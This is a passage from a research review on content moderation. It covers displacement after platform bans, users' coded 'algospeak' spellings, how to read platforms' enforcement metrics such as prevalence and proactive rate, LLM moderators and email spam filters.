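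In 2018, Reddit also banned eating disorder forums. In *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024) compared later discussions of eating disorders on Reddit, TikTok and Twitter (now X). They collected 2.6 million tweets, almost 15,000 TikTok videos and about 400,000 Reddit posts and comments. On Twitter, which they considered the least moderated of the three, they found clusters of users who promoted anorexia and mostly shared each other's posts. Discussions on Reddit and TikTok focused more on recovery and were more closely linked to ordinary topics such as fitness and dieting.

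The researchers conclude that effective moderation reduces the harm, which may be right, but their design gives this little support. The Reddit data start in 2019, after the bans, and come from the forums that survived, so they would include few forums promoting eating disorders whatever had happened to those forums' members. The team also searched TikTok and Twitter for the same words, some of which TikTok blocked. The study's results would be the same if Reddit and TikTok had driven their most committed users to Twitter. Lerman and colleagues couldn't follow individuals between platforms, so they can't say who left Reddit in 2018, where they went or whether they became more extreme.

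On TikTok, several misspelled hashtags, apparently meant to get past moderation, led to videos about recovery, a detail that hashtag counts tend to miss. Platforms that treat every disguised word as a sign of harmful intent would restrict some of the people they want to protect.

### Communities that built their own sites

Some Reddit communities stayed together by moving to their own websites. Members of r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it, set up a site after Reddit banned the forum in November 2017. Moderators of r/The_Donald, a very large forum for supporters of Donald Trump, also built a replacement site. They directed members to it in early 2020, when Reddit restricted who could post, and Reddit banned the forum that June.

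Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, compared activity in the two Reddit forums with activity on the sites that replaced them. In both cases, the new site had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than the forum had had, even though the move was about as well organised as such moves can be, with a ready-made destination and leaders telling people where to go.

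Newcomers may be the most important of the three. People browsing Reddit can come across a subreddit by accident, but few find a separate website that way. A community that recruits more slowly will probably do less harm in the long run, although the study covered only months.

The researchers also checked whether the people who moved became more extreme. They scored posts with Perspective, the toxicity classifier that is easy to fool with respellings, and counted words that might indicate radicalisation, such as terms for groups that members saw as enemies. Both measures rose among users from r/The_Donald, but users from r/Incels showed no comparable increase.

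As with the Instagram variants, the average could rise because milder members stayed behind. The researchers reduced this problem by following accounts with the same username on both sites. But these people posted under different rules before and after the move. Reddit's moderators and administrators would have deleted some of the worst posts, and members would have held back others to avoid a ban, so the same views could produce harsher posts on a site that tolerated them.

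For r/The_Donald, fewer posts reappeared, but those that did were more toxic. These changes have opposite effects in the formula for remaining harm. The study doesn't show which effect was larger, because nobody knows how much more harmful a post becomes when its toxicity score rises by a given amount.

Displacement seems to have been complete in at least one case. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting its website. Parler was offline for several weeks. In *Deplatforming Did Not Decrease Parler Users' Activity on Fringe Social Media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) studied two panels totalling 112,705 people whose devices recorded which sites and apps they used.

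A study compared active Parler users with other panel members. Parler's shutdown raised the chance that a Parler user visited another fringe network, such as Gab or Rumble, on a given day by about 11 percentage points on desktop computers and 16 on mobile devices. Parler users' total activity on fringe social media, including Parler, didn't fall.

This is the strongest evidence here that blocked activity can move elsewhere, because the panels recorded many possible destinations at once. But Parler's users were unusual because they had already looked for an alternative to the big platforms, and several nearly identical ones were easy to reach. Members of an ordinary Reddit forum would give up more by leaving. The panels recorded visits, not what people wrote or read, so the study doesn't show whether Parler's users became more extreme on the other networks.

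### Removing leaders and prominent accounts

Facebook has tried removing the people who run hate groups while leaving their audience on the platform. In *Disrupting Hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six of these operations, each of which removed known members of an organisation that Facebook had banned. They worked at Meta and used its internal data to compare the organisations' audiences with similar users outside those audiences.

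After the removals, the remaining audience on average saw and produced less hateful content. People on the edge of the network also interacted less with one another. The people closest to the removed members showed signs of a backlash at first, but over time they too became less involved with the network and with hateful content. This suggests that a study covering only the first few weeks after a ban could reach the wrong conclusion.

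These results leave out the removed members and anything the audience did elsewhere. Someone who followed a leader to Telegram and stopped posting hateful comments on Facebook would count as an improvement. Meta's own researchers were evaluating Meta's policy, although outsiders could hardly have done the study, because they can't see which posts each user views.

Twitter's removal of about 70,000 accounts after the Capitol attack raises the same difficulty. *Post-January 6th Deplatforming Reduced the Reach of Misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) tracked more than 500,000 American users before and after the removals. Less misinformation circulated afterwards, including among people who had followed the banned accounts but were not banned themselves. Many other users who had regularly shared misinformation left Twitter without being banned.

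The removals happened during an extraordinary few weeks of news, so it is hard to say how much of the decline they caused. Some of the people who left Twitter may also have joined the fringe networks that were growing that month. Twitter's feeds could therefore have improved considerably while these people read as much misinformation as before. The Twitter study can't rule this out because it didn't follow people to other platforms. The Parler study did, but it covered Parler's users rather than people who had left Twitter, and it recorded their visits instead of what they read.

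### What each design can detect

These studies' results differ partly because some cover more platforms than others. Researchers who study one platform will tend to find less displacement than researchers who track people across several, even if users behave the same way.

| Study | Comparison | Displacement it could detect | Displacement it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chancellor and colleagues | Before and after, no control group | Respelled tags on Instagram | Untagged posts, other platforms |
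| Chandrasekharan and colleagues | Similar users and forums | Other Reddit forums | New codes, new accounts, other sites |
| Cima and colleagues | The same users before and after | Other Reddit forums | New accounts, other sites |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021 | The same community before its move | The replacement site | All other destinations |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023 | Panel members who didn't use Parler | Other fringe networks | Changes in what people wrote |
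| Thomas and Wahedi | Similar Facebook users | Other parts of Facebook | Other platforms, the removed leaders |

Only the two studies by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured activity on another service. One found that activity shrank a good deal in the move, and the other found no decrease. They examined different events, so the results don't contradict each other, but two cases are too few to say which is typical.

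None of the six studies could assign restrictions at random, either. Platforms act against a community when it is growing, misbehaving or in the news, and any of those can affect what happens next. A forum that is unusually active in the month Reddit bans it might well have calmed down without the ban. Control groups help more the closer they match the restricted community, but it's difficult to find a match for a forum like r/The_Donald.

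In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) reports a randomised experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. For randomly chosen users, the experiment replaced the personalised feed with random posts, without banning anything. This was meant to stop people with a taste for hateful content, mostly about minorities, from receiving more of it than others. Because the users were chosen at random, differences between the groups can be attributed to the feed.

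Users with the random feed saw 27% less toxic content, but they also used the platform 35% less. If the 27% refers to the number of toxic posts seen, the drop in use would be enough to explain it. These users also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they did see. This increase came from those who had been most interested in toxic content beforehand, who used the platform less and looked for the posts that the feed no longer showed them.

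This randomized experiment supports half of what Gerrard suspected, since people who already wanted the content made an effort to find it. The other half, that a restriction protects people who aren't yet involved, remains open. The 27% is an average across users, and a random feed could even show people with little interest in hateful posts more of them than their old feed did. Kalra also has data from only one platform. The heaviest consumers of hateful posts were among those who spent less time there, and the experiment, though it covered 8 million people, can't show what they did with the rest of their time.

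## What users do and say when they guess at the rules

Interviews can partly explain why people respell words, which the studies of banned hashtags and forums couldn't do by counting what people posted. The interviews suggest that many people who disguise their wording think they are following the rules but expect the platform to punish them anyway, and some of the rules they are trying to avoid may not exist.

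### Creators who think they have done nothing wrong

For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators who used algospeak. In June 2022, they compiled 70 well-known examples of algospeak from news articles and social media posts, searched TikTok for each one, and picked out creators who used the term in its coded sense. They messaged 198 of them and interviewed the 19 who agreed, for half an hour on average. Most lived in the United States, all were between 19 and 32, and they had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. The researchers asked what influenced their decision to use algospeak, how much their experience of TikTok's algorithm contributed to that decision, and how using algospeak affected the way they expressed themselves.

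TikTok had already taken action against most of the creators. According to Klug and colleagues, who reported on the same interviews, it had removed videos by eight of them, temporarily stopped five from uploading and banned three, in some cases permanently. The creators thought these videos were harmless. TikTok removed one sex educator's diagram of a vulva. Another creator, who makes educational videos about sexual assault, wrote the word "harassment" on a video, and TikTok took it down for harassment. The creator found that videos stayed up if the word was partly censored.

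Nine of the 19 described learning what TikTok would accept by trial and error. Sixteen concluded that it checked for keywords in captions, hashtags and on-screen text, so they put most of their disguises there. Some thought TikTok also checked the soundtrack and began whispering certain words. Others wrote "fake body" on videos that showed some skin, believing this would stop the software from counting them as nudity. They had no way to check whether this worked.

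Fourteen of the creators considered algospeak effective, and one put its success rate at 90%. But twelve had noticed that TikTok learned the codes over time. One said that "s3x" had stopped working, so people had moved to "seggs", and another expected TikTok to catch on to "seggs" too. The creators said that a completely new word lasted longer than a respelling, and that a code became riskier once it was popular. The researchers' own searches give some independent support to the claim that TikTok learns the codes, since three of the 70 terms brought up no videos, only reminders of TikTok's rules or crisis hotline numbers.

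The interviews can't show how often TikTok makes mistakes, because the researchers had only the creators' word that the removed videos were harmless. When looking for participants, the researchers also left out videos with graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism, to protect themselves and the people they interviewed. The finding that creators use algospeak to protect harmless content therefore partly reflects whom they approached. And because they found people by searching TikTok for codes, they would have missed creators who never used any and those who had stopped posting.

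Interviews are also poor evidence on whether the codes work. A creator who changes a word and sees the video stay up doesn't know whether the original would have stayed up too. One of the 19 creators believed that TikTok had shadowbanned a video about LGBTQ+ issues ten times before the eleventh attempt reached the For You feed. The creator had used a lot of algospeak, but a different moderator or chance could also explain the result.

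### Who fears suppression, and who else uses codes

*They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (Calhoun and Fawcett, 2023) studied the language of TikTok videos and found that creators most often disguised words about race, gender and sex. In Yates's interview *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), Calhoun said that people of all backgrounds censored their own wording, but that those who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. Many of the examples came from creators who were Black, transgender or queer.

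Calhoun thinks that TikTok's moderation affects these groups disproportionately, but says there are no public statistics on it, so the study gives stronger evidence of who is afraid than of whose fears are justified. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) describes documents leaked in 2019, in which TikTok told moderators to suppress content by users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok called this a blunt measure against bullying and said it had ended the practice. Users who remember the leak have a reason to suspect the company whenever a video does badly.

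TikTok users also disguise words for reasons other than fear of removal. They copy each other's jokes, and Calhoun and Fawcett found that people had begun to disguise words in videos that were at little risk of removal, to be creative, to comment on society or to show which side they were on. "Le dollar bean" started when TikTok's text-to-speech voice misread "le$bean" in a video by a lesbian couple. Lesbian users then adopted it as a name for themselves, so a platform that blocked the phrase would be blocking a community's slang.

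People who spread false medical claims use the same techniques. In *Folk Theories of Avoiding Content Moderation*, Moran, Grasso and Koltai (2022) analysed posts and temporary "stories" by anti-vaccine influencers on Instagram. The influencers used respellings, among other tactics, to disguise words related to vaccines while Instagram was increasing its moderation of the subject. Media Matters' *Vaccine misinformation still runs wild* reports that anti-vaccine posts still up on Instagram often misspelled "covid" and "vaccine" or used emoji. Media Matters searched only for surviving posts, so its report doesn't show that the misspellings kept them up. Instagram may have missed plainly worded posts just as often.

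This overlap makes disguise a poor signal. Biggio and colleagues advised counting distorted lettering as evidence of spam, which made sense because honest senders had little reason to distort it. On TikTok, sex educators and people discussing suicide prevention do have a reason.

### Disguised captions on 200,000 film summaries

Interviews with people who use algospeak can't show how common it is. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, counted one kind of disguised word in 200,913 Chinese videos from 96 YouTube channels. In the videos, a narrator retells the plot of a film, with captions printed in the picture. Zhao chose them because they contain a lot of text and often involve violence or sex, and because creators tend to disguise a word in the caption while saying it normally.

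Software first extracted the captions from the picture. After training GPT-4o further on 20 examples, Zhao used it to find words in which Latin letters replaced Chinese characters. In a summary of *The Hobbit*, for example, the creator kept the first character of the word for "elf" (*jingling*) and replaced the second with an L. Zhao checked the model's suggestions by hand, kept 2,067 disguised terms, and counted how often creators used each word in its ordinary and disguised forms. The count leaves out emoji, substitute words and omissions, so the true amount of algospeak is higher.

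About 80% of the channels used at least one of these disguises, but only 15% of the videos did. Even the words on Zhao's list usually appeared undisguised. Across all topics, they occurred about 3.3 million times, and creators disguised them about 90,000 times, or 2.7%. However, 30% of the channels disguised over a tenth of the listed words they used.

The table shows some of the topics. The last two columns compare videos in which the creator promotes a sponsor's product with videos the same channels posted on the same day without such an advert.

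| Topic | Times disguised | Share disguised, all videos | Share disguised, with advert | Share disguised, same day without advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| "First", "most" and similar | 10,082 | 1.8% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| Blood | 3,495 | 2.4% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
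| Sex | 1,586 | 2.7% | 2.6% | 5.6% |

The third row is the strangest, because "first" and "most" are not offensive. China's advertising law bans absolute claims such as "the best", and platforms enforce it against sellers. Creators applied the rule to film summaries too, though these aren't adverts. They even disguised "last", which in Chinese contains the character for "most". A vice president of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has said that the restriction applies only to e-commerce, and that a popular substitute for "money" comes from rumours the company has already debunked.

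Creators also disagree with each other about what is risky. Some check their text with Cizhua or Check51, commercial tools that flag sensitive words. Zhao restored the original wording in a sample of captions and ran it through both tools, which flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had disguised. They also flagged thousands of words that creators had mostly left undisguised. As Zhao points out, the tools' makers have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, so the tools are no guide to what Douyin restricts. But if everyone were responding to the same filter, we would expect more agreement.

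Zhao expected creators with sponsors to be more careful, since they have more to lose. Instead, after allowing for caption length and audience size, videos with adverts had a disguise rate 1.3 percentage points lower. The rate was higher for some topics, including superlatives and blood, which Zhao interprets as caution about topics that Douyin and the law explicitly warn against. That is plausible for superlatives. But only 498 videos contained adverts, and both differences are under one percentage point, so they may be due to chance. Zhao doesn't explain why the rate was lower for the other topics, though sponsors may prefer captions that people can read.

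All of these videos were on YouTube, where Douyin's rules don't apply. Of the 96 channels, 73 also had Douyin accounts under the same name, usually with many more followers there. Zhao argues that when creators post the same video everywhere, the strictest platform influences the wording most, and its restrictions reach viewers in other countries. Chinese speakers abroad may therefore read captions that reflect a law that doesn't apply where they live.

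This is a kind of displacement, but of self-censorship rather than banned content. The evidence is indirect, because Zhao couldn't collect the Douyin videos for comparison. It also doesn't show that the creators believed YouTube had the same rules, because anyone who reuses a finished video keeps its captions without extra work. Dash, a technology blogger, gives a better example of habit in *We are going to kill "unalive"* (2026). He has heard people say "unalived" in ordinary conversation, where there is no filter to avoid.

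### Words that platforms say they don't ban

A YouTube spokesperson told BBC News that the company "does not have a list of banned or restricted words". Meta and TikTok also denied suppressing posts for using particular words. Yet TikTok's report to the state of California mentions lists of banned words. The statements may be compatible if a listed word only triggers a closer look, but the distinction will matter little to a creator whose video disappears after that look.

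The companies also said they always notify users when they remove or suppress a post. But a TikTok creator who hasn't switched on analytics can't tell a restricted video from a boring one.

Creators therefore look for clues in their view counts, which can mislead them. In August 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" because they expected platforms to hide news of the protests. The linguist Adam Aleksic told viewers there was no evidence of this. He said the joke made people want to join in, so the coded videos became more popular than ordinary ones, and users took the difference as proof of censorship.

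The BBC also asks why TikTok hasn't suppressed "unalive" by now if it wants to limit videos about murder. That is a good argument that TikTok has no crude ban on the subject. But TikTok could still have a filter that treats the plain word as one sign among many, in which case disguising the word could help a little. Ariana Jasmine Afshar, a political creator, is certain that algospeak has sometimes helped her evade censorship. But when the BBC asked whether the code had made a difference to her "music festival" video, she said she had no clue.

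Researchers could settle some of this by making pairs of videos that differ in one word, posting them from many accounts in random order, and comparing the views. A creator can't easily do the same alone, because views vary so much. If similar videos commonly differ by a factor of four or five (a standard deviation of 1.5 on a natural logarithmic scale), detecting a 20% loss of views by the usual statistical standards would take about 700 videos with the plain word and 700 with the coded one. Detecting a loss of half would take about 75 of each. These figures are rough and the spread is invented, but they suggest that a creator who compares a handful of videos is mostly seeing random variation.

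Nobody seems to have published a test like this on users' posts. The closest is The Markup's investigation of YouTube's advertising tools, *How We Discovered Google's Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021). Google, which owns YouTube, lets advertisers search for videos to place adverts on. The Markup found that a secret list blocked results for some hateful phrases but missed many others. After Google responded by blocking more terms, 14 terms on the journalists' list, about 16%, were still available. Google blocked another 11 when the journalists asked about these.

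Google's new blocks, unlike the old ones, returned the same response as a word with no matching videos, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a term is on the list. The case shows that a platform company can keep a hidden word list, but this list applied to advertisers' searches, so it is weak evidence of whether YouTube restricts videos for their wording.

More openness might reduce the guessing, although there is little evidence on how much. Queer users of Douyin sometimes get explanations directly from moderators, unlike users of Western platforms, according to the abstract of a 21-person study in the US National Science Foundation's repository. They still adjust their wording. Douyin's public denials haven't persuaded the film channels to stop either, which Zhao attributes to a lack of trust. Creators have seen others punished, and altering a caption takes almost no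 effort.

### What the guessing costs

Coded language is a bigger problem for people whose work depends on plain words. A Hindustan Times article of August 2026 describes Tanaya Narendra, an Indian doctor and sexual health educator. Two years earlier, Meta had flagged several of her videos as sexual and told her that it would no longer recommend her account to people who didn't follow it. She didn't want to spend time on appeals, so she now spells "sex" as "seggs" in her subtitles and uses nursery names for the genitals, though as a doctor she encourages people to use the correct words without shame.

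Meta had told Narendra about the restriction, but she was guessing at the remedy, and the article doesn't report whether the new vocabulary brought her audience back. One of the sex educators whom Klug and colleagues interviewed complained of spending more time dodging the software than making useful videos. Another disguises words in the closed captions, which presumably makes the videos harder for deaf viewers to follow.

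Some viewers don't understand the substitute words. Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, told BBC News that TikTok removed several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on a single day, while Instagram and YouTube left them up. He began calling Epstein "the Island Man" and noticed that a large part of the audience wouldn't know whom he meant. In Fillies and colleagues' model, readers lose the meaning past a certain point, and being new to a channel can be enough to put someone past it. Dash reports that older people usually don't know what "unalive" means unless they have children or study internet culture. That is one blogger's impression, and none of these studies tested viewers' understanding.

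People who search for help using a medical term may not find an educator who has disguised it, while those who know the code may find the educator but also less reliable accounts that use it. If TikTok recognises a code, it can show a crisis line to people who search for that code, as it did for some of Steen and colleagues' terms.

Disguised words also get past filters that readers set up for themselves. Many people mute words about subjects they find distressing, but as Dash points out, muting stops working once everyone uses misspellings and emoji. A survivor of sexual assault who has muted "rape" will still see posts that say "grape", even though the people who wrote them were only trying to get past the platform's filter.

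Other people don't post at all. Danish Sait, a comedian in Bengaluru, filmed an episode of his YouTube series in a gun shop but never uploaded it, because friends warned him that YouTube might remove the video or the whole channel. They also worried about legal action, so moderation was only part of the reason. Sait dropped his video, whereas the anti-vaccine influencers whom Moran and colleagues studied kept posting. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that friction can deter cautious people with lawful things to say more than people determined to break the rules. Platforms' error figures can't include a video like Sait's, because it was never posted.

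## What the operators of filters report about their own results

Unlike creators, who see only what happens to their own posts, the company running a filter can see what happens to everyone's. Several companies regularly publish figures that cover more than any outside study. But they choose what to count, and readers can easily mistake the two numbers the companies cite most for the share of rule-breaking content that a filter stops.

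### Prevalence and the proactive rate

Prevalence is the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. If five out of 10,000 views are of hate speech, its prevalence is 0.05%. Meta (2024) estimates prevalence by sampling content and labelling it for violations. Because the measure counts views, one hateful post with a million views adds as much to prevalence as a million hateful posts with one view each.

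The proactive rate is the share of removed content that the platform found before a user reported it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* bases the rate only on "the violating content we actioned", so a post that nobody found does not affect it.

Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts (the numbers are invented). Software finds 38, users report two others, and the platform removes all 40. The proactive rate, the share of removed posts that software found before users reported them, is 95%, but the platform has removed only 4% of the hateful posts. If the platform then makes reporting harder and receives one report instead of two, the proactive rate rises to 97% even though the platform removes one fewer post.

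Suppose a filter removes 40 of 1,000 hate speech posts before anyone sees them. If each of the other 960 gets 100 views, and people view all posts on the platform 200 million times, prevalence (the share of views that are of hate speech) is 0.048%. Without any removals it would have been 0.05%. Prevalence is low in both cases because hate speech is a tiny part of what people look at, so a low figure doesn't show that the filter is working.

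### The 2021 disclosures

Facebook's own figures were close to this example. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a data scientist at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what American companies tell investors. According to Just Security, one complaint contrasted Facebook's claims that it found over 90% of the hate speech it removed with internal records suggesting that it removed "as little as 3-5%" of all hate speech.

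CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes a 2021 study that put the share of content acted on at 3–5% for hate and about 0.6% for violence and incitement. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* includes a different document, which estimated that under 5% of hate speech was deleted and called even that optimistic. In 2019, a senior engineer estimated the share at 2% and thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term.

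It's less clear what these are percentages of. The figures CBS quotes seem to be shares of hateful posts. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, a shortened *Wall Street Journal* report, describes them as shares of views, meaning that the removed posts had generated 2% or 3–5% of all views of hate speech. If the researchers counted only views that had happened, the estimate would leave out posts that the filter deleted at upload, which are some of its most effective removals. Just Security also warns that executives and internal researchers framed their numbers differently, and that the documents behind the complaint weren't public. So it is well established that Facebook's staff believed removals dealt with only a few percent of the problem, but the exact percentage is less certain.

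The documents suggest another reason the proactive rate was flattering. Fox Business reports that in 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. With fewer reports from users, software accounted for a larger share of the remaining cases.

In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) denied on Facebook's behalf that the company had misrepresented its progress. The proactive rate had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, he wrote, but it "doesn't tell us what we are missing", so Facebook considered prevalence more important. Prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05%. Besides removing posts, the software could show doubtful ones to fewer people or stop recommending the groups they came from. Rosen gave no estimate of his own for the share of hate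 speech that Facebook removed.

This is a reasonable defence of prevalence, since a hateful post that hardly anyone sees probably does less harm. It is weaker evidence that the filter worked. Rosen credited improved AI with a "significant portion" of the fall, but there was no comparison group, and the amount of hate speech people post changes with the news. If the internal estimates are even roughly right, most of any effect the AI had must have come from showing posts to fewer people.

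A tiny percentage can still amount to a very large number. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, calculated that people could be seeing hate speech on Facebook up to 10 billion times a week (Fortune, 2020). Facebook replied that its figure shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about the average user. That is true, but the same limit applies when the company cites the figure as reassurance, because an average doesn't show what happens to the people who receive most of the abuse.

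### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that it would rely more on user reports for the rest. It had removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in ten of these removals were mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company switched off the systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it used to ban.

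eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. For bullying and harassment, the number fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Spam removals halved in one quarter, from 730 million to 366 million, but much of that drop was from an unusually high level, since the figure a year earlier was 436 million.

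Meta says that prevalence stayed about the same in most areas. The main exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher than in Q1 | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
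| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Each report compares a quarter with the one before or, since Meta began reporting twice a year, with the end of the previous half-year. Over the whole period, the figure tripled. The change in labelling may account for a large part of that, so the amount of violent content that got through did not necessarily triple. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increases in several categories mainly to labelling. However, Meta attributes part of the rise in two of these quarters to the loosened filter. According to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it then took steps to limit the increase.

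Meta says it halved its moderation mistakes in the United States by the end of the first quarter of 2025 and had cut them by more than 75% by August. It then began to publish its precision, the share of removals that were correct, which was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025. By the middle of 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

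A 75% cut in mistakes may come partly from removing fewer posts. If a platform removes 1,000 posts and 20% of the removals are wrong, it makes 200 mistakes. If it removes 500 and 10% are wrong, it makes 50, which is 75% fewer, but the error rate has only halved. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argued that Meta's numbers looked better partly because the company was looking for fewer violations. Meta's precision figure avoids this problem, but it leaves out everything the filter missed.

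Outside researchers found much worse results for Facebook comments aimed at members of the US Congress. The Center for Countering Digital Hate analysed nearly eight million comments aimed at 100 members in the six months before and after the change. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, according to ASIS International (2026), an association for security professionals. Asked about the study, Meta told AFP that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased throughout 2025 (*Watchdog*, 2026).

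Both could be right, because comments to politicians are a very small part of what people see on Facebook, and abuse there could triple without visibly affecting prevalence. Meta also measures prevalence against its current rules, so comments it now allows no longer count as hateful. But the study covers the first months of Donald Trump's second term, when people may have written to politicians more often and more angrily, and it had no comparison platform that kept its old rules.

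Taken at face value, these numbers mean Meta removed less than half as much hateful content and people saw no more of it. That would fit the 2021 estimates, since cutting removals that covered only a few percent of hateful views would have little effect. But the rewritten rules could produce the same result, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Other platforms and outside checks

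YouTube's violative view rate is very similar to prevalence. YouTube put the rate at 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, more than 70% lower than three years earlier. TikTok reports removals as a share of uploads. In the first quarter of 2025, it removed about 211 million videos, or just under 1% of uploads, and reported a proactive rate of 99%. The companies can't be ranked by these figures because their rules and denominators differ.

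Since September 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required very large platforms to send a public database a statement of reasons for each restriction they impose. The statements follow a common format and include whether software detected the content and made the decision. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci studied 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They found that much of the data was inconsistent and that X had the most inconsistencies. The database also has no entry for a post that a platform never noticed, so even perfect records would not show how much platforms miss.

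In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, Rosen announced that the accounting firm EY would audit Meta's metrics for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded in 2022 that Meta had stated them fairly according to Meta's own criteria. The audit makes it unlikely that Meta invented the numbers, but it doesn't address the 2021 complaint that a correctly calculated proactive rate gave the wrong impression.

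### Operators' claims about LLM moderators

Meta has reported the most about moving enforcement to large language models. It says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered around 80 languages. In early tests, one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much sexual solicitation by adults as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports of accounts impersonating famous people fell by 80%.

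These are the company's own results from tests it chose to describe, and it gives no sample sizes. The only claim about a whole platform is that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits LLMs with closing gaps in enforcement.

In March 2026, Meta said that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence too, and that its next reports would reflect this. If Meta uses similar models to remove posts and to label the samples, a disguise that gets past the first model may also get past the second, and the post would stay up and be counted as permitted. Human labellers also miss codes, but they are less likely to miss the same ones as the filter.

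Other platforms are making the same change without Meta's resources. Many relied on Perspective, a toxicity classifier that researchers have been fooling since 2017 and that its developers are now retiring. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested possible replacements on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted groups sometimes use among themselves in a friendly way. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The paper tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation. None reliably agreed with the communities' judgements, and all did worst on language from Black communities.

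Only the models that take their policy from the prompt could be adjusted, and giving them explicit definitions changed their explanations more than their decisions. This casts doubt on whether operators can keep LLM moderators up to date by rewriting a prompt, at least where the meaning depends on who is speaking. But the general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, were far from the newest.

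### Email spam

Email is the strongest evidence that filters can keep working for a long time. Spammers have spent about three decades trying to beat email filters for profit, and any of them can open an account to test messages. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At that rate, up to about 15 million a day would still get through.

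Google's 99.9% figure has some of the same weaknesses as Meta's figures. Google can count only the spam it recognises, the figure leaves out legitimate mail that ends up in the spam folder, and much of what Google blocks is probably so crude that any filter would catch it. However, email users can see whether their inbox is full of spam, so it would be hard for Google to keep claiming a figure that was wildly wrong.

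Much email filtering doesn't depend on wording. The receiving server has the network address of the computer contacting it and can refuse addresses with a record of sending spam. It can also check whether the owner of a domain name, such as a bank's, authorised the message. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to authenticate them, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep the share that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. Building up a trusted domain takes a spammer much longer than respelling a word, and the first big mailing may ruin the domain's reputation.

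Changes in wording still affect filters, which need constant updates to keep up. In 2023, Google replaced the part of Gmail's spam classifier that turns text into numbers with a version designed to handle misspellings and lookalike characters. Google said the change improved spam detection by 38% and cut false positives by 19.4%. So after about twenty years of updates, altered text was apparently still getting past that classifier fairly often, though other checks may have stopped most of the messages. Lowd and Meek's spam experiments suggested that frequent retraining restores a filter's effectiveness, and Gmail gets new training examples whenever a user clicks "report spam".

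Filters also don't have to stop every message to make spamming unprofitable. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how many sales spam produced. They infiltrated Storm, a network of home computers that criminals had infected and used to send spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to their own copy of an online pharmacy. The copy recorded what visitors tried to buy but took no payment.

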